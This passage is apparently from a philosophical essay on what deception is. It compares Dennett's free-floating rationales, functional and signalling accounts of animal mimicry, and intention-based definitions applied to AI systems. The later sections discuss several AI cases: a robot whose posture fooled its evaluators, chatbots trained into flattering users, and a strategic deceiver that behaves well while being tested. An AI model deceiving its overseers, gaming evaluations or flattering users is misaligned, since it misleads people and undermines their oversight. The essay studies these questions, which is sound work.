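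Sober also leaves open whether a true causal story always needs a law behind it. He thinks biology has generalisations that would serve as laws, such as the biologist Ronald Fisher's model of sex ratios. In this model, if males outnumber females in a certain kind of population, selection will favour producing daughters. This holds for possible populations as well as actual ones, but it is a mathematical truth, and some philosophers want laws to be discoveries about the world. Even if every particular cause does fall under a law, the law need not be about flies or deception, just as the rain at Waterloo can have prevented a cavalry charge without there being any law about mud.

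### Whether the rationale adds anything

Benzon complains that Dennett turns a concept into a thing, but he also has a simpler objection. In *Dan Dennett, "Everybody talks that way"* (2015), he argues that a free-floating rationale is redundant once a biologist has described the parent bird, the fox and the chicks, and has worked out what the parent loses and gains by the display. In his view, the rationale is an elaborate name for a pattern the biologist has already spotted, and it makes nothing more predictable.

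Benzon accepts that it helps to imagine what a bird would say to itself. He suggests that this works because it puts our mental equipment for dealing with other people to a new use. He compares it with an old memory technique, in which a speaker imagines walking through a temple and finding a point of the speech at each stop. The illustrator Irving Geis similarly imagined walking through molecules to understand their structure. For Benzon, the usefulness of the bird's imagined soliloquy is no more evidence of a reason in nature than the usefulness of these techniques is evidence that a speech is a temple or a molecule is a building.

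Whether the rationale adds anything depends on what the pattern includes. If the pattern includes only what happens at the nest, the rationale adds that birds perform the display because it fools predators. Watching a single encounter could show that the display fools the fox, just as a fallen branch may fool a walker, but it could not establish why birds perform the display.

If the pattern includes the whole history of selection, Benzon is right that the rationale adds no further fact, but it can still be a useful way to classify facts. The hoverfly's bands and the robot's posture have almost nothing in common physically, but calling both solutions to the problem of seeming to be something else draws attention to a likeness that separate accounts of predation and reward would not show by themselves. This benefit is modest, and an ordinary word like "reason" could provide it without the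 claim that the reason is free-floating.

### Darwinian paranoia

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks talk of this kind can do harm. In a 2009 book he warned against "Darwinian paranoia", the biologist Richard Francis's term for the habit of explaining every outcome of evolution by "reasons, plots, and strategies". He accepted that imagining agents with agendas can help biologists, but thought people find it hard to stop once they start. An agenda makes sense of things in a way that a list of causes does not, so people may think they understand something when they have only found a good story about it.

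Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) debated *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* with its author, Godfrey-Smith. Dennett praised the book highly but objected that he had expected "a parade of Bad Examples" and found none. He noted that molecular biologists find it useful to describe an arms race between stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome and the genetic elements that combat them. He also accused Godfrey-Smith of using the same idiom when it suited him, as when he wrote about how groups of cells deal with a "problem".

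Godfrey-Smith admitted that he had not compared the successes of this way of thinking with its failures, and that no argument of principle can refute a rule of thumb that works. But he did give an example of a failure, from the work of Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli. Some microbes carry gene A, some carry gene B, and some carry neither. Either gene makes its carrier release a chemical that helps its neighbours but lowers its own fitness. Carrying both genes is fatal. If the carriers of A live alongside the carriers of B, and the third kind lives only with its own, both A and B will spread. Yet no carrier of A ever helps another carrier of A, and the same goes for B. A biologist who assumed that altruism survives only when it benefits copies of the selfish gene that causes it would expect this altruism to die out.

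Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, largely sides with Godfrey-Smith and adds examples from laboratory work. Certain bacteria produce a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface of a liquid, where they can get oxygen. Mutants then appear that get the oxygen without making glue, and when they multiply, the mat collapses. Biologists called these mutants cheats, which made them look like a problem that any successful group would have to solve. Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested instead that the cheats might act something like seeds for the mats, since they can leave a doomed mat and start another. In a later experiment, groups whose life cycle used the cheats became fitter than groups that had to get rid of them. Veit thinks the word "cheat" had made this possibility hard to see. Corina Tarnita, who studies social behaviour in microbes, goes further and would replace such words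 with neutral terms like "non-producers", though Veit doubts that biologists can drop the old vocabulary so quickly.

These examples meet Dennett's challenge, but they count more against careless descriptions of rationales than against rationales themselves. Rainey and Kerr corrected the story about cheats by proposing a better rationale, that the mutants did something useful for the group. "Deceiver" could mislead biologists as "cheat" did. Someone who thinks of a hoverfly as a swindler may forget that birds sometimes pass over a doubtful insect out of caution, or may never ask whether the bands do anything else for the fly.

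Veit grants that treating animals as agents often uncovers free-floating rationales, but he has more serious doubts about applying this approach to microbes and to evolution in general. He also reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's distinction between treating an organism or gene as an agent and treating natural selection as one. Okasha would abandon the second practice because it encourages the idea that selection steers organisms towards perfection. Dennett's Mother Nature is an example of the second practice, even though Dennett came to stress that selection can only filter the variants that happen to arise.

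### What the rationale leaves out about the animal

One can accept this talk of agents and still think Dennett's version is too simple. When biologists apply decision theory or game theory to behaviour, they can picture nature as choosing a strategy, which the animal then uses to choose what to do. The animal's particular senses, memory and limited time restrict which strategies are available, so its design constrains the model. Dennett tends to reason in the opposite direction, from what a rational agent would need to what the animal must be like.

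The rationale for the broken-wing display fits a bird that displays whenever a large animal comes within ten metres, and it fits equally well a bird that first checks whether the animal is looking. Only the second bird has any sensitivity in action, but we cannot tell from the rationale which kind of bird actually exists. A modeller would ask what a plover can detect, what drawbacks each rule would have for it and how many chicks each rule would save.

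Dennett can accept most of this. His killjoy interpretation separates the reason for the display from what goes on in the bird, and he can include the bird's limitations when he works out the reason. His prediction that moths hunted only by bats will lack eye spots already depends on what bats can see. But in 1983 he was also offering ethologists a way to find out what animals know and want, and a rationale gives them at most a list of possibilities to test.

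### Which parts of Dennett's claim survive

Fodor's argument does not refute the claim that hoverflies have bands because of how birds respond to them, provided that causes are enough to settle what there was selection for. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini come close to granting this when they explain why polar bears are white. Dennett cannot have a single correct wording of the reason, but he never required one. Benzon's objection is also compatible with the causal claim and rules out only the suggestion that a rationale is something beyond it.

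Godfrey-Smith and Veit give biologists good reasons to be wary of talk about Mother Nature, but a biologist can say what a fly's bands are for without such talk. Dennett can still say what a trait is for despite the objection about design, but he cannot quickly infer from this how the animal works. The rationale that survives the objection is a fact about why a misleading trait exists, and it is compatible with almost anything going on inside the creature, including nothing at all. Whether such a creature is a deceiver depends on whether deceiving takes more than having a trait with that kind of history.

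## The view that a trait deceives when its function is to mislead

According to Artiga and Paternotte, a trait is deceptive if it misleads and exists because it misleads, whatever the animal wants or knows. On this view, the fly's bands deceive the bird, and their history only explains why the fly has them.

### Function and failure

The account depends on the idea of an etiological function, which is the effect of a trait that explains, through its history of selection or design, why the trait exists. A screwdriver is for turning screws because somebody made it for that, even if nobody ever uses it. Organs get their functions from natural selection instead of a designer. Hearts were selected because they pump blood, not because they thump, so pumping is their function. A thing can fail to perform its function, as a diseased heart does, and it can do many things that are not its function.

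Artiga and Paternotte use this gap between function and effect to define deception. A state M is deceptive if and only if:

1. M has the etiological function of causing a misinformative state, or of keeping the target from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
2. M leads to a misinformative state.

"State" here can mean a colour pattern, a behaviour or a single remark. The clause about keeping information from the target covers animals that usually call when they find food but stay silent when the others are unlikely to discover it. The philosopher Vladimir Krstić gives a shorter version in *We should move on from signalling-based analyses of biological deception* (2023), on which a state is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead and it misleads.

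The definition is supposed to separate deception from accident and error. Definitions of human deception usually do this by requiring an intention to mislead. But fireflies and flowers have no intentions, so this requirement excludes cases that biologists treat as standard. If we drop it, every mistake that one animal causes in another counts as deception.

On this view, a hoverfly's bands are deceptive. Earlier banded flies left more young because birds took them for wasps, and the bands still mislead birds that know wasps. A fallen branch may mislead a walker just as thoroughly, but its shape has no function, so it is not deceptive.

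A true warning can also mislead. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give an alarm call when there is no predator, and take food while the dominant monkeys are distracted. Suppose a capuchin calls because it has seen a predator, but a companion that has lost food to this trick concludes that there is no danger. The call has caused a false impression, but that is not its function, since such calls exist because they have warned of real predators. The same is true when a capuchin calls because it mistakes a bush for a predator.

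If the local birds can always tell a banded fly from a wasp, the fly's bands have the function of misleading but do not mislead, so they fail the other condition. Artiga and Paternotte treat "deceive" like "convince", as a verb that implies success. Krstić's later book, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025), omits the requirement of success, so the bands would still count as deceptive on its account. Ordinary English allows both uses, since an advertisement that nobody believes can be deceptive without having deceived anyone.

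A function cannot always belong to a type of behaviour regardless of context, because a capuchin's false alarm may sound exactly like a true one. Krstić therefore assigns functions to behaviours in contexts. Playing dead may have the function of misleading in front of a bear, but not on a stage. This solves the problem only if something has favoured the behaviour in that context, such as the food a monkey gained from earlier false alarms, or if the monkey intends the result.

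### How much history a function needs

Artiga and Paternotte imagine a mutation that suddenly makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error rather than deception, because the misuse's effects are not what made it spread. By the same reasoning, the first hoverfly whose chance yellow tinge put off a bird was not deceptive, although a descendant with the same tinge might be. The distinction looks arbitrary if we are interested in what happens to the bird, which is equally wrong both times, but it makes more sense if we want to know why the colour is there, since only the descendant has its colour because of birds' mistakes.

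Artiga and Paternotte argue that a trait's function can depend on what has maintained it recently. This is their reply to the objection that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire a function, because their targets keep evolving better defences. A trait also doesn't have to spread to every member of the species to have a function. Some male scorpion flies mimic females to obtain the insects that other males offer when courting, then give these insects to real females. This mimicry is plainly an adaptation, though it could hardly work if every male relied on it.

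### Deception in signalling theory

Biologists and philosophers who study animal communication often define deception without mentioning functions. In their models, a sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal, and the target, who sees only the signal, chooses an action. Each then receives a payoff that depends on the action and the state. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures how much information a message m carries about a state q as

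I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q | m) / P(q)]

where P(q) is the probability of the state before the message and P(q | m) its probability given the message. These are objective chances from the target's position, so the target need not have beliefs. A signal misinforms if it raises the probability of a state that does not obtain, or lowers the probability of the one that does. It deceives if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the target's expense.

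Fireflies are the favourite example. Females of the genus *Photinus* answer the flashes of passing males, which fly down to mate. *Photuris* females imitate the answer and eat the males that come. Suppose that a patch of grass has a 10 per cent chance of containing a receptive *Photinus* female, a 5 per cent chance of containing a *Photuris* female, and an 85 per cent chance of containing neither. Both kinds of female always answer, and empty grass never does. Once a male sees an answer, the chance of a mate is 10/15, or about 67 per cent, and the chance of a predator is about 33 per cent.

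If a predator sent the answer, it has raised the probability that a mate is present from 10 to 67 per cent when there is no mate. This is about 2.74 bits of misinformation, or log₂(0.667/0.10). The signal is deceptive because the predator gains a meal when the male flies down, and he would have done better to stay away.

But on Skyrms's definition, the honest female misinforms the male as much as the predator does. Although no predator is there, her answer raises the probability of one from 5 to 33 per cent, which is also about 2.74 bits. The only reason she does not count as a deceiver is that flying down is the male's best response to her. Signalling theorists therefore have to include costs and benefits in the definition of deception, because otherwise an honest but ambiguous signal would count as deception.

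Krstić objects that some deceivers send no signal at all, and Artiga and Paternotte supply the cases. Some passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs, and *Heliconius* butterflies, whose larvae eat the plants, avoid them. A cichlid fish in Lake Malawi pretends to be dead and attacks the small scavengers that approach. The sea dragon looks like seaweed. On a widely used definition, a signal works partly because the target's response to it has evolved too, but predators have not evolved to swim past sea dragons. Widening the word "signal" to include these cases would make it cover almost anything an animal can notice. The objection limits the scope of the signalling definition but does not show that the definition is wrong about fireflies.

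A more serious objection to requiring that the target lose is that this excludes, by definition, deception that benefits the target. People tell white lies, which may benefit the person who hears them, and some will tell a lie that leaves them slightly worse off if it helps someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte could find no comparable case in other animals and had to invent some. *Altruistic Deception* (Birch, 2019) offers a real candidate. Pied babblers in the Kalahari make a purring call as they feed their young, which learn to associate it with food. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr in the minutes following an alarm, when they have no food to give, and the fledglings come towards them and away from the predator. If adults do this because fledglings expect food, it is much like a white lie.

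"Functional" is also used more loosely in writing on AI. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) calls its definition functional, but applies it to behaviours that mislead people or other AI systems and produce outcomes in line with the system's objectives. The definition does not require that the behaviour exist because it misleads, so it is closer to the sender's benefit in signalling theory than to an etiological function.

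### Two objections about being misinformed

Artiga and Paternotte deliberately left open what a misinformative state is. Birch argues that this causes trouble. If a misinformative state is a false belief, the account may exclude insects. If it is a state that raises the probability of something untrue, as in Skyrms's definition, the account includes too much.

Some monkeys might have a single alarm call for both leopards and eagles. When a leopard appears, the call raises the probability of a leopard, but also of an eagle. The call's function is to put hearers into this half-informed state, so it would count as deceptive, even though the caller is doing its best with one call. An appeal to payoffs could show that the honest firefly is not deceptive, but Artiga and Paternotte have given up costs and benefits, so they cannot excuse the monkey in the same way.

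Birch's own definition depends on why the target responds as it does. A male firefly flies down to a *Photuris* because flying down benefits him when the flash comes from a mate, and the flash makes a mate more probable. Flying down to predators has never benefited males, so those encounters don't explain why males respond to the flash. The monkeys, by contrast, respond to their one call because responding has benefited them with both leopards and eagles. Birch adds that selection must have maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the target's response, and acknowledges that this is close to requiring a function. He therefore agrees with Artiga and Paternotte that deception depends on history, but he also considers the target's history.

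*Animal deception and the content of signals* (Fallis and Lewis, 2021) raises a different puzzle. An animal that sees a mimic learns something true, that it is dealing with either the real thing or a mimic, so it is unclear how the mimic has misled it. In the firefly example, a predator's answering flash even makes the male's probabilities more accurate, though he is about to be eaten. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. The male's score falls from about 1.6 to 0.9 because the flash has correctly ruled out empty grass.

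Birch reports that Fallis and Lewis had earlier accepted the consequence that the *Photuris* flash is not deceptive. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether we should then rename the flash a signal for mating or luring prey, once the predators are taken into account. In their 2021 paper, Fallis and Lewis instead propose a new account of signal content, on which the mimic does mislead its target. This seems better, because a theory that doesn't count the firefly's flash as deceptive fails to explain one of the cases it was meant to explain.

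### Deception as a kind of mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, answer both objections by requiring that the target be in a state that misrepresents the world. They treat deception as a kind of mimicry, reversing the usual view. A trait mimics a model when its function is to put the target in the same representational state as the model would, by partially copying the model. The mimicry is deceptive when the trait's function is to produce that state with false content. For example, a stick insect's shape has the function of making a predator represent a twig where there is none.

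Monarch and viceroy butterflies are mimics that do not deceive. Both taste unpleasant, and they look alike, so a bird that has tried one avoids both. A bird that sees a monarch cannot tell which of the two it is, but the resemblance only withholds information. By the same reasoning, the monkeys with one alarm call do not deceive. Artiga and Paternotte therefore withdraw the suggestion that withholding information from the target is enough for deception. A moth that matches the bark deceives a bird that represents the trunk as empty, but not a bird that has no view about whether the trunk is empty.

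The model that a deceiver imitates need not exist. One caterpillar looks like a snake, but not like any particular species. A liar may produce a sentence that nobody has said before, and Artiga and Paternotte treat it as a copy of what an honest speaker would say. A lie gets its function from the speaker's intention, just as a screwdriver gets its function from its maker's intention, so the definition covers both liars and stick insects.

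This answers Birch, but it requires an account of what a bird's state represents, and why it represents a wasp and not "a wasp or something that looks like one", which would be true of a hoverfly. Artiga and Paternotte suggest, among other options, that the content depends on what the bird's internal mechanism has the function of detecting. That function depends on a second history, that of the bird's learning or evolution, which raises Fodor's question about whether a frog's snapping is aimed at flies or at dark specks. The reply used against Fodor can help here too. Birds learn to avoid banded insects because wasps sting, and harmless lookalikes don't teach them this.

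Cautious birds, like the great tits that avoided good mimics even though they could tell them from wasps, are another difficulty. A bird that represents an insect only as possibly a wasp has made no mistake, so if deception strictly required false content, the mimic would not have deceived it. In a footnote, Artiga and Paternotte consider requiring only that the trait make a false representation more probable. The account probably needs this weaker requirement, which would let it include the cautious bird, since a predator's hesitation may be all that a mimic gains.

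The words "with false content" also raise a difficulty. The example of imagined flies with stings showed that the falsity of the birds' impression adds nothing to the protection the bands give. The bands may therefore have the function of making birds represent a wasp, and this representation is false because flies have no stings. A defender could accept this and call a trait deceptive when its function is to produce a representation that is false in the circumstances in which selection favoured the trait. This definition would still include the hoverfly and exclude the monarch.

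### People who mislead without meaning to

Krstić (2025) sees no reason to require an intention in people, since the account requires none in flies. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* distinguishes a behaviour's function from its result. When a western hognose snake meets a predator, it may play dead, rolling over with its mouth open and its tongue hanging out. The function of this behaviour is to mislead, and the result is that the predator goes away. A swindler intends both to mislead the victim and to get the money. But someone could want only the result and not know that misleading brings it about.

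Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna, a poisonous plant, to widen their pupils and look beautiful. Modern studies have found that people's pupils widen most when they look at someone they find sexually stimulating, and Krstić argues that wide pupils are attractive because they give a false, unconscious impression of sexual interest. The women could not have known this, so they did not intend to give that impression. Krstić holds that they were still deceiving, like the *Photuris* female, who flashes and gets food without knowing why it comes.

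The example illustrates how deception could occur without intention, but it isn't conclusive. Perhaps men liked wide pupils without forming any impression of what the women felt, in which case belladonna was an ornament and didn't mislead them about the women's feelings. Even if men did form a false impression, the women's intention gives the practice the function of making them beautiful, though its success with admirers may also have given it the function of misleading those men. Krstić's argument requires that misleading admirers helped keep the practice going, and studies of modern pupils cannot show that it did.

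On this view, deception can be unintended, but it still differs from misleading someone by mistake or by accident, because neither of those acts has the function of misleading. Krstić illustrates mistakes and accidents with an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which you and I keep donkeys in the same field and I decide to shoot mine. If I shoot yours because I take it for mine, that is a mistake. If mine moves as I fire and the bullet hits yours, that is an accident. Similarly, someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells you so has misled you by mistake, while someone who means to text you a smiling face but hits the sad one has misled you by accident.

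This matters most for self-deception. If deceiving requires an intention to mislead, a self-deceiver must apparently both know the truth, to hide it, and not know it. Many philosophers avoid this paradox by describing self-deception as biased reasoning, in which a wish leads someone to misread the evidence. Krstić objects that misreading evidence is only a mistake, not deception.

On his own analysis, people deceive themselves when a desire, an emotion, an interest or an unconscious strategy leads them to behave in a way whose function in that context is to mislead, and the behavior does mislead them. For example, a man who is bad at his job may blame his boss for each failure. Blaming the boss makes him less anxious, and he may notice this, but he need not know that it works by misleading him. He therefore has no plan to hide from himself, and the paradox does not arise.

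It is hard to establish that the habit's function is to mislead, because blaming the boss would presumably make the man feel better even when the boss really was at fault. Krstić allows that the same behaviour may be self-deceptive in one context and not in another. But we then need some reason, beyond the man's being wrong, to think that the habit persists because it misleads him. Without such a reason, the functional analysis comes close to the view that self-deception is biased reasoning.

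### Dennett's reason and the deceptive trait

Dennett and the functional theorists explain the broken-wing display by the same history of selection. For Dennett, that history supplies a reason for the display that nobody had in mind. Artiga and Paternotte describe functions as "reasons for existence", which is very close to his free-floating rationales, but they also call the display deceptive.

These claims are compatible because having a reason to mislead is different from being misleading. A forger has reasons for printing a false banknote, but the banknote deceives the shopkeeper without having any reasons itself. In natural selection there is no forger, so nobody has the reason, but the product can be just as deceptive. This is one way to read Dennett's answer of "Yes and no" to whether a dim bird's display is deceptive.

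Dennett disagrees with Artiga and Paternotte about how definite the facts are. On the functional account, whether a trait is deceptive depends on its function. Dennett thinks we have some freedom in describing nature's purposes, so if "deceiving birds" and "being treated as a wasp" are equally good descriptions of what a wasp mimic's bands are for, it is partly up to us whether the bands are deceptive. Artiga and Paternotte could accept this in borderline cases, but if it were true of mimicry in general, their definition would often fail to settle whether a trait is deceptive.

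The two views can also disagree about a creature with no history, such as one that formed by chance this morning and behaves exactly like a practised liar. Dennett counts anything the intentional stance predicts well enough as a believer, so he could call the creature a liar straight away. On the functional account, its falsehoods could get the function of misleading only from its intentions. But on some of the theories of representation that Artiga and Paternotte are willing to adopt, what a state represents depends on past selection or learning, so the creature has no intentions yet.

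Real animals have evolutionary histories, but the functional account, like Dennett's rationale, does not distinguish a plover that checks whether the fox is looking from one that drags its wing whether or not the fox is looking. If both displays have the function of misleading, both are deceptive when they succeed. The same is true of a moth's eye spots, which cannot respond to anything a predator does.

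## The view that a deceiver must itself aim at a false belief

Many philosophers would deny that the hoverfly or the grasping robot deceives anyone, because they think a deceiver must itself aim to give its target a false belief. Nothing shows that the fly or the robot has such an aim, and natural selection and gradient descent have no aims. On this view, the bird and the evaluator are mistaken, but nothing has deceived them.

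### The traditional definition

One dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, objects that this definition is too broad. Under it, a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive whoever sees it. The definition would also cover honest mistakes, such as when Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

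The traditional definition excludes such cases because it also requires the deceiver to cause the false belief intentionally and to know or believe that it is false. The deceiver can use any method, such as making a true statement that implies something false, or packing a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief.

Philosophers have challenged both conditions. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan allowed for unintentional deception, as Krstić does. Bas van Fraassen doubted that the deceiver must think the belief false. Suppose Michael has no opinion about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that it is safe, and the bridge is dangerous. We would naturally say that he deceived her, though Mahon does not think the example settles the matter.

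Philosophers who think that deception must be intentional often use "mislead" for causing false beliefs in any way. In these terms, the hoverfly misleads birds without deceiving them. Artiga and Paternotte could accept this and say that they use "deceive" more widely, so part of the dispute is verbal. But calling something a deceiver can lead people to expect it to try another trick when the first one fails, which a hoverfly cannot do.

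### Why the definition is hard to apply to AI

To apply the traditional definition to an AI system, we would have to know what the system believes and intends. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, points out that philosophers disagree about whether current systems have beliefs or intentions at all. Even if they agreed that systems do, it would be hard to tell which ones a particular system had. With other people, we can rely on an inborn ability to infer what others think, on introspection, and on what humanity has learned about itself over thousands of years, but none of this was developed for language models. Tarsney expects intentions and desires to be harder to identify than beliefs.

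Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind*, set out several views of what language models are doing. One is that a model is a parrot that repeats patterns from its training text and means nothing by them. Another is that it simulates characters. If someone prompts a chatbot to sell cars for more than they are worth, the dishonest intention belongs to the salesman character, and the model does not share it, just as an actor does not share a villain's wishes. A third view is that training first teaches the model to play many characters and then favours one, the helpful assistant. This leaves open whether the model also has goals of its own. Berger and Dung think that which view is right matters for judging risk, but that this is hard to test because a model playing a deceiver looks very much like a model that is itself deceiving.

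### States that are simpler than beliefs

Thormann, who formerly published as Berger, tries to keep the structure of the traditional definition without first settling these disputes. The proposal, which is still a draft, replaces beliefs and desires with simpler states that Thormann calls g-beliefs and g-desires, short for "generalized". They are belief-like and desire-like because of how they guide behaviour, and they must meet two conditions:

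1. Together, the two states function to cause behaviour that tends to bring about the desired situation if the belief-like state is true.
2. The two states combine flexibly. With the same desire-like state, a different belief-like state can lead to different behaviour, and the reverse is also true.

A thermostat meets both conditions. If it is set to 20 degrees and measures 17, it turns the heating on. It would keep the heating off if it measured 22 instead, or if it were set to 15.

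Some animal signals fail the second condition. Suppose a warning call always makes the animals that hear it flee. The call both indicates that a predator is near and directs them to run. The animals have no separate state about the predator that could combine with another desire, such as a desire to get a better look. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations. A bird that drags its wing whenever a predator appears may have only this kind of representation.

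Belief-like states do not require consciousness or even a mind, so they should be easier to attribute to a machine than beliefs. They can also be badly wrong. Thormann suggests a chatbot trained to satisfy its users might acquire the belief-like state that every user's idea is brilliant, because acting on it earned good ratings.

### The definition clause by clause

Thormann defines strategic deception in terms of these states. Take the tenant who lies to a debt collector, and suppose the lie is that a cheque is in the post. The tenant strategically deceives the collector if and only if:

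1. The tenant's behaviour causes the collector to believe something false, that a cheque is on its way, or keeps the collector from believing the truth.
2. The tenant has the belief-like state that no cheque is on its way.
3. The behaviour results from the tenant's own states in the way that such states function to cause behaviour. The tenant has a desire-like state directed at the collector's believing in the cheque, and a belief-like state that saying so will bring this about.

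If the collector does not believe the tenant, the tenant has only attempted to deceive. The same is true if somebody else in the house posted a cheque that morning without the tenant's knowledge.

Under the third clause, a thermostat cannot deceive anyone, because it can represent only temperatures. If a faulty thermostat displays 20 degrees in a room at 17, a shivering visitor might conclude that she must be ill. The thermostat has misled her, but nothing in it represents what she thinks. If the landlord had rigged the display to save on fuel, the landlord would be the deceiver.

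No one has shown that the grasping robot meets the third clause either. Its posture may be conditioned deception, which is evolved or learned behaviour that misleads without aiming to make anyone believe anything. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish this from the strategic deception they want detectors to find.

### Where history comes back in

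The traditional definition concerns what a deceiver intends and believes at the time, not how it came to have a mind. Thormann's definition, however, depends on history, because "function" in it means etiological function. A state is belief-like only if it exists because it was useful in guiding behaviour during evolution, learning or training, or because a designer meant it to guide behaviour. A belief-like state can therefore be false, since a thing can fail to perform its function.

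Artiga and Paternotte also rely on history, but they allow it to directly give a behaviour the function of misleading. For Thormann, history gives functions to the states that produce the behaviour. A customer-service program might acquire states that track what customers believe because these helped it clear up misunderstandings. If it later used those states to create a misunderstanding, then on Thormann's view it could be a strategic deceiver the first time it misled anyone. A hoverfly could not be one, even if its ancestors had fooled birds for many generations.

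The liar that formed by chance this morning is awkward for Thormann too, because none of its states would have an etiological function, so it could not deceive strategically. This is odd for a view on which deception depends on the deceiver's own aims. Thormann mentions a version closer to Dennett's view, in which we attribute these states to a system when they best explain its behavior. The problem may matter little in practice, since AI systems have histories of design and training.

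### Two definitions that require less

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) begins with the minimal condition that a system can deceive if it can cause false beliefs, or keep others from acquiring true ones, and does so because those false beliefs serve its goals. Dung holds that a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it is useful for explaining and predicting its behaviour, much as in Dennett's intentional stance. The goal need not be an internal state that controls what the system does. An opossum that plays dead can deceive by this standard, and the grasping robot probably can too.

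Dung then compares the systems that meet this condition along five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skillfulness is how likely the system is to succeed, explicitness is whether it has explicit internal representations, and situational awareness is how much information it has about its circumstances. Dung therefore treats much of what Thormann requires of a strategic deceiver as something that varies among deceivers.

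Tarsney's definition applies to statements and does not require the system to have any particular mental state. A statement is deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, in which they have seen all the available relevant information and had enough time to think. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a drug works, and would settle on 60 per cent under these conditions. A statement that moves the patient's estimate to 30 or 90 per cent is deceptive. One that raises it to 70 is not, because 70 is closer to 60 than 40 was.

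Tarsney avoids comparing beliefs directly with the truth because that could permit a system to manage people's beliefs for their own good, for instance by hiding a vaccine's side effects so that they correctly conclude it is safe. The definition also covers true statements that mislead. A news channel might report one real crime after another by members of some group and leave viewers with a false idea of how often the group commits crimes.

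### The wrong date on the phone

Thormann uses a story to show what these definitions leave out. It is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday, and she believes it. She tells her friend John to hurry or they will be late for the Tuesday seminar. He laughs and asks whether she is still learning the days of the week. Mary hates being belittled, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe that it is Tuesday.

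Mary has made a mistake and passed it on, and few people would say she deceived John. The traditional definition and Thormann's second clause both give this result, because she did not think what she told him was false. But on Tarsney's definition her statement is deceptive, since John would have known the day if he had seen all the relevant information. Thormann argues that she meets Dung's condition too, because she showed John the phone to stop him mocking her, and his false belief served that goal.

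The example is less decisive against Dung than against Tarsney. The mockery stopped because John believed Mary, and it would have stopped just as well if the phone had been right. Dung could therefore say that Mary did not act as she did because the belief was false. But falsity was no more useful to the hoverfly or the grasping robot than it was to Mary, and most liars would be glad if their lies turned out to be true. If deception required the falsity itself to be useful, very little would count as deception.

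Dung replies more convincingly that, for creatures with beliefs, what they believe matters more to deception than whether the false belief they cause serves their goals. Mary has beliefs, so the minimal condition need not settle her case. Thormann wants to extend this concession to machines with belief-like states. Suppose a language model has picked up from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user asks, the model says the emoji exists and links to a forum post as evidence. If the model has a belief-like state that the emoji exists, it has made the same mistake as Mary.

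Tarsney could accept that the model's answer is deceptive in the intended sense. Tarsney's definition is meant to support stricter standards for what AI systems tell people, and the user's false belief needs correcting whatever the model believed. Thormann acknowledges that neither Dung nor Tarsney set out to define strategic deception. If we want to know whether a statement will leave people worse informed, Tarsney's definition is more useful than one that first requires us to examine the speaker's mind.

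### Does a deceiver's aim make it more dangerous?

Thormann also argues that strategic deception deserves its own category because of the risks it creates. A strategic deceiver has states that track what its target already believes, what evidence the target has seen and what would persuade them, so it can adapt its deception to somebody it has never met. A system that misleads people but can't deceive strategically probably can't do this. To adapt flexibly and systematically, it would need internal states that carry information about its target and shape its behaviour accordingly. It would be a huge coincidence if it had such states without training, selection or design having given them that function, and if they did have that function, the system would be a strategic deceiver.

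The argument shows that the first system is more likely to succeed with any particular person, but not that the second is harmless. Tarsney writes that a system able to persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician "poses a danger regardless of what's going on inside its head". A fixed message that fools only 2 per cent of its readers will mislead two million people if 100 million read it. The message doesn't have to adapt to new readers if they share the weakness it exploits, just as a hoverfly's bands work on any bird that has learned to avoid wasps.

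Thormann agrees with Tarsney's remark but replies that the capacity for strategic deception is a better sign that a system can persuade people in this way. Tarsney allows in a footnote that a system intending to deceive may succeed in a wider range of circumstances. A language model can also hold separate conversations with millions of people, so a fixed message has no advantage in scale. If two systems reach the same number of people, the one that adapts should normally mislead more of them.

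The difference may matter most when people try to stop the deception. Smith and colleagues accept that simpler kinds of deception can do serious harm, citing chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and may feed their delusions. Developers can measure flattery and change the training to reduce it, but a strategic deceiver that understood its situation might behave well while being measured. This is a good reason to worry more about strategic deception, though a fixed response can also defeat a test, as the grasping robot's posture did. A second camera would have exposed the robot, however, and nothing suggests that it would have looked for a way to fool both.

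This argument supports Thormann's third clause better than the second. The ability to adapt comes from tracking the target and does not require the deceiver to think that its claim is false. When John laughed at Mary, she adapted by producing better evidence. A sales program could track its customers' doubts closely and be as persuasive as a liar while having no state about whether its product works, like Michael with the bridge. Training might even favour sincere error, as with the chatbot that takes every idea to be brilliant.

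The second clause makes some difference to risk, because a liar has a reason to keep people away from the truth. If John had suggested checking a calendar, Mary would have gone with him, whereas someone who knew that it was Monday would have tried to change the subject. But a program indifferent to the truth might also steer customers away from independent reviews if it had learned that reviews reduce sales. Whether a system tracks and manages what people believe seems to matter more for judging danger than whether it takes those beliefs to be false.

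### False beliefs that are no coincidence

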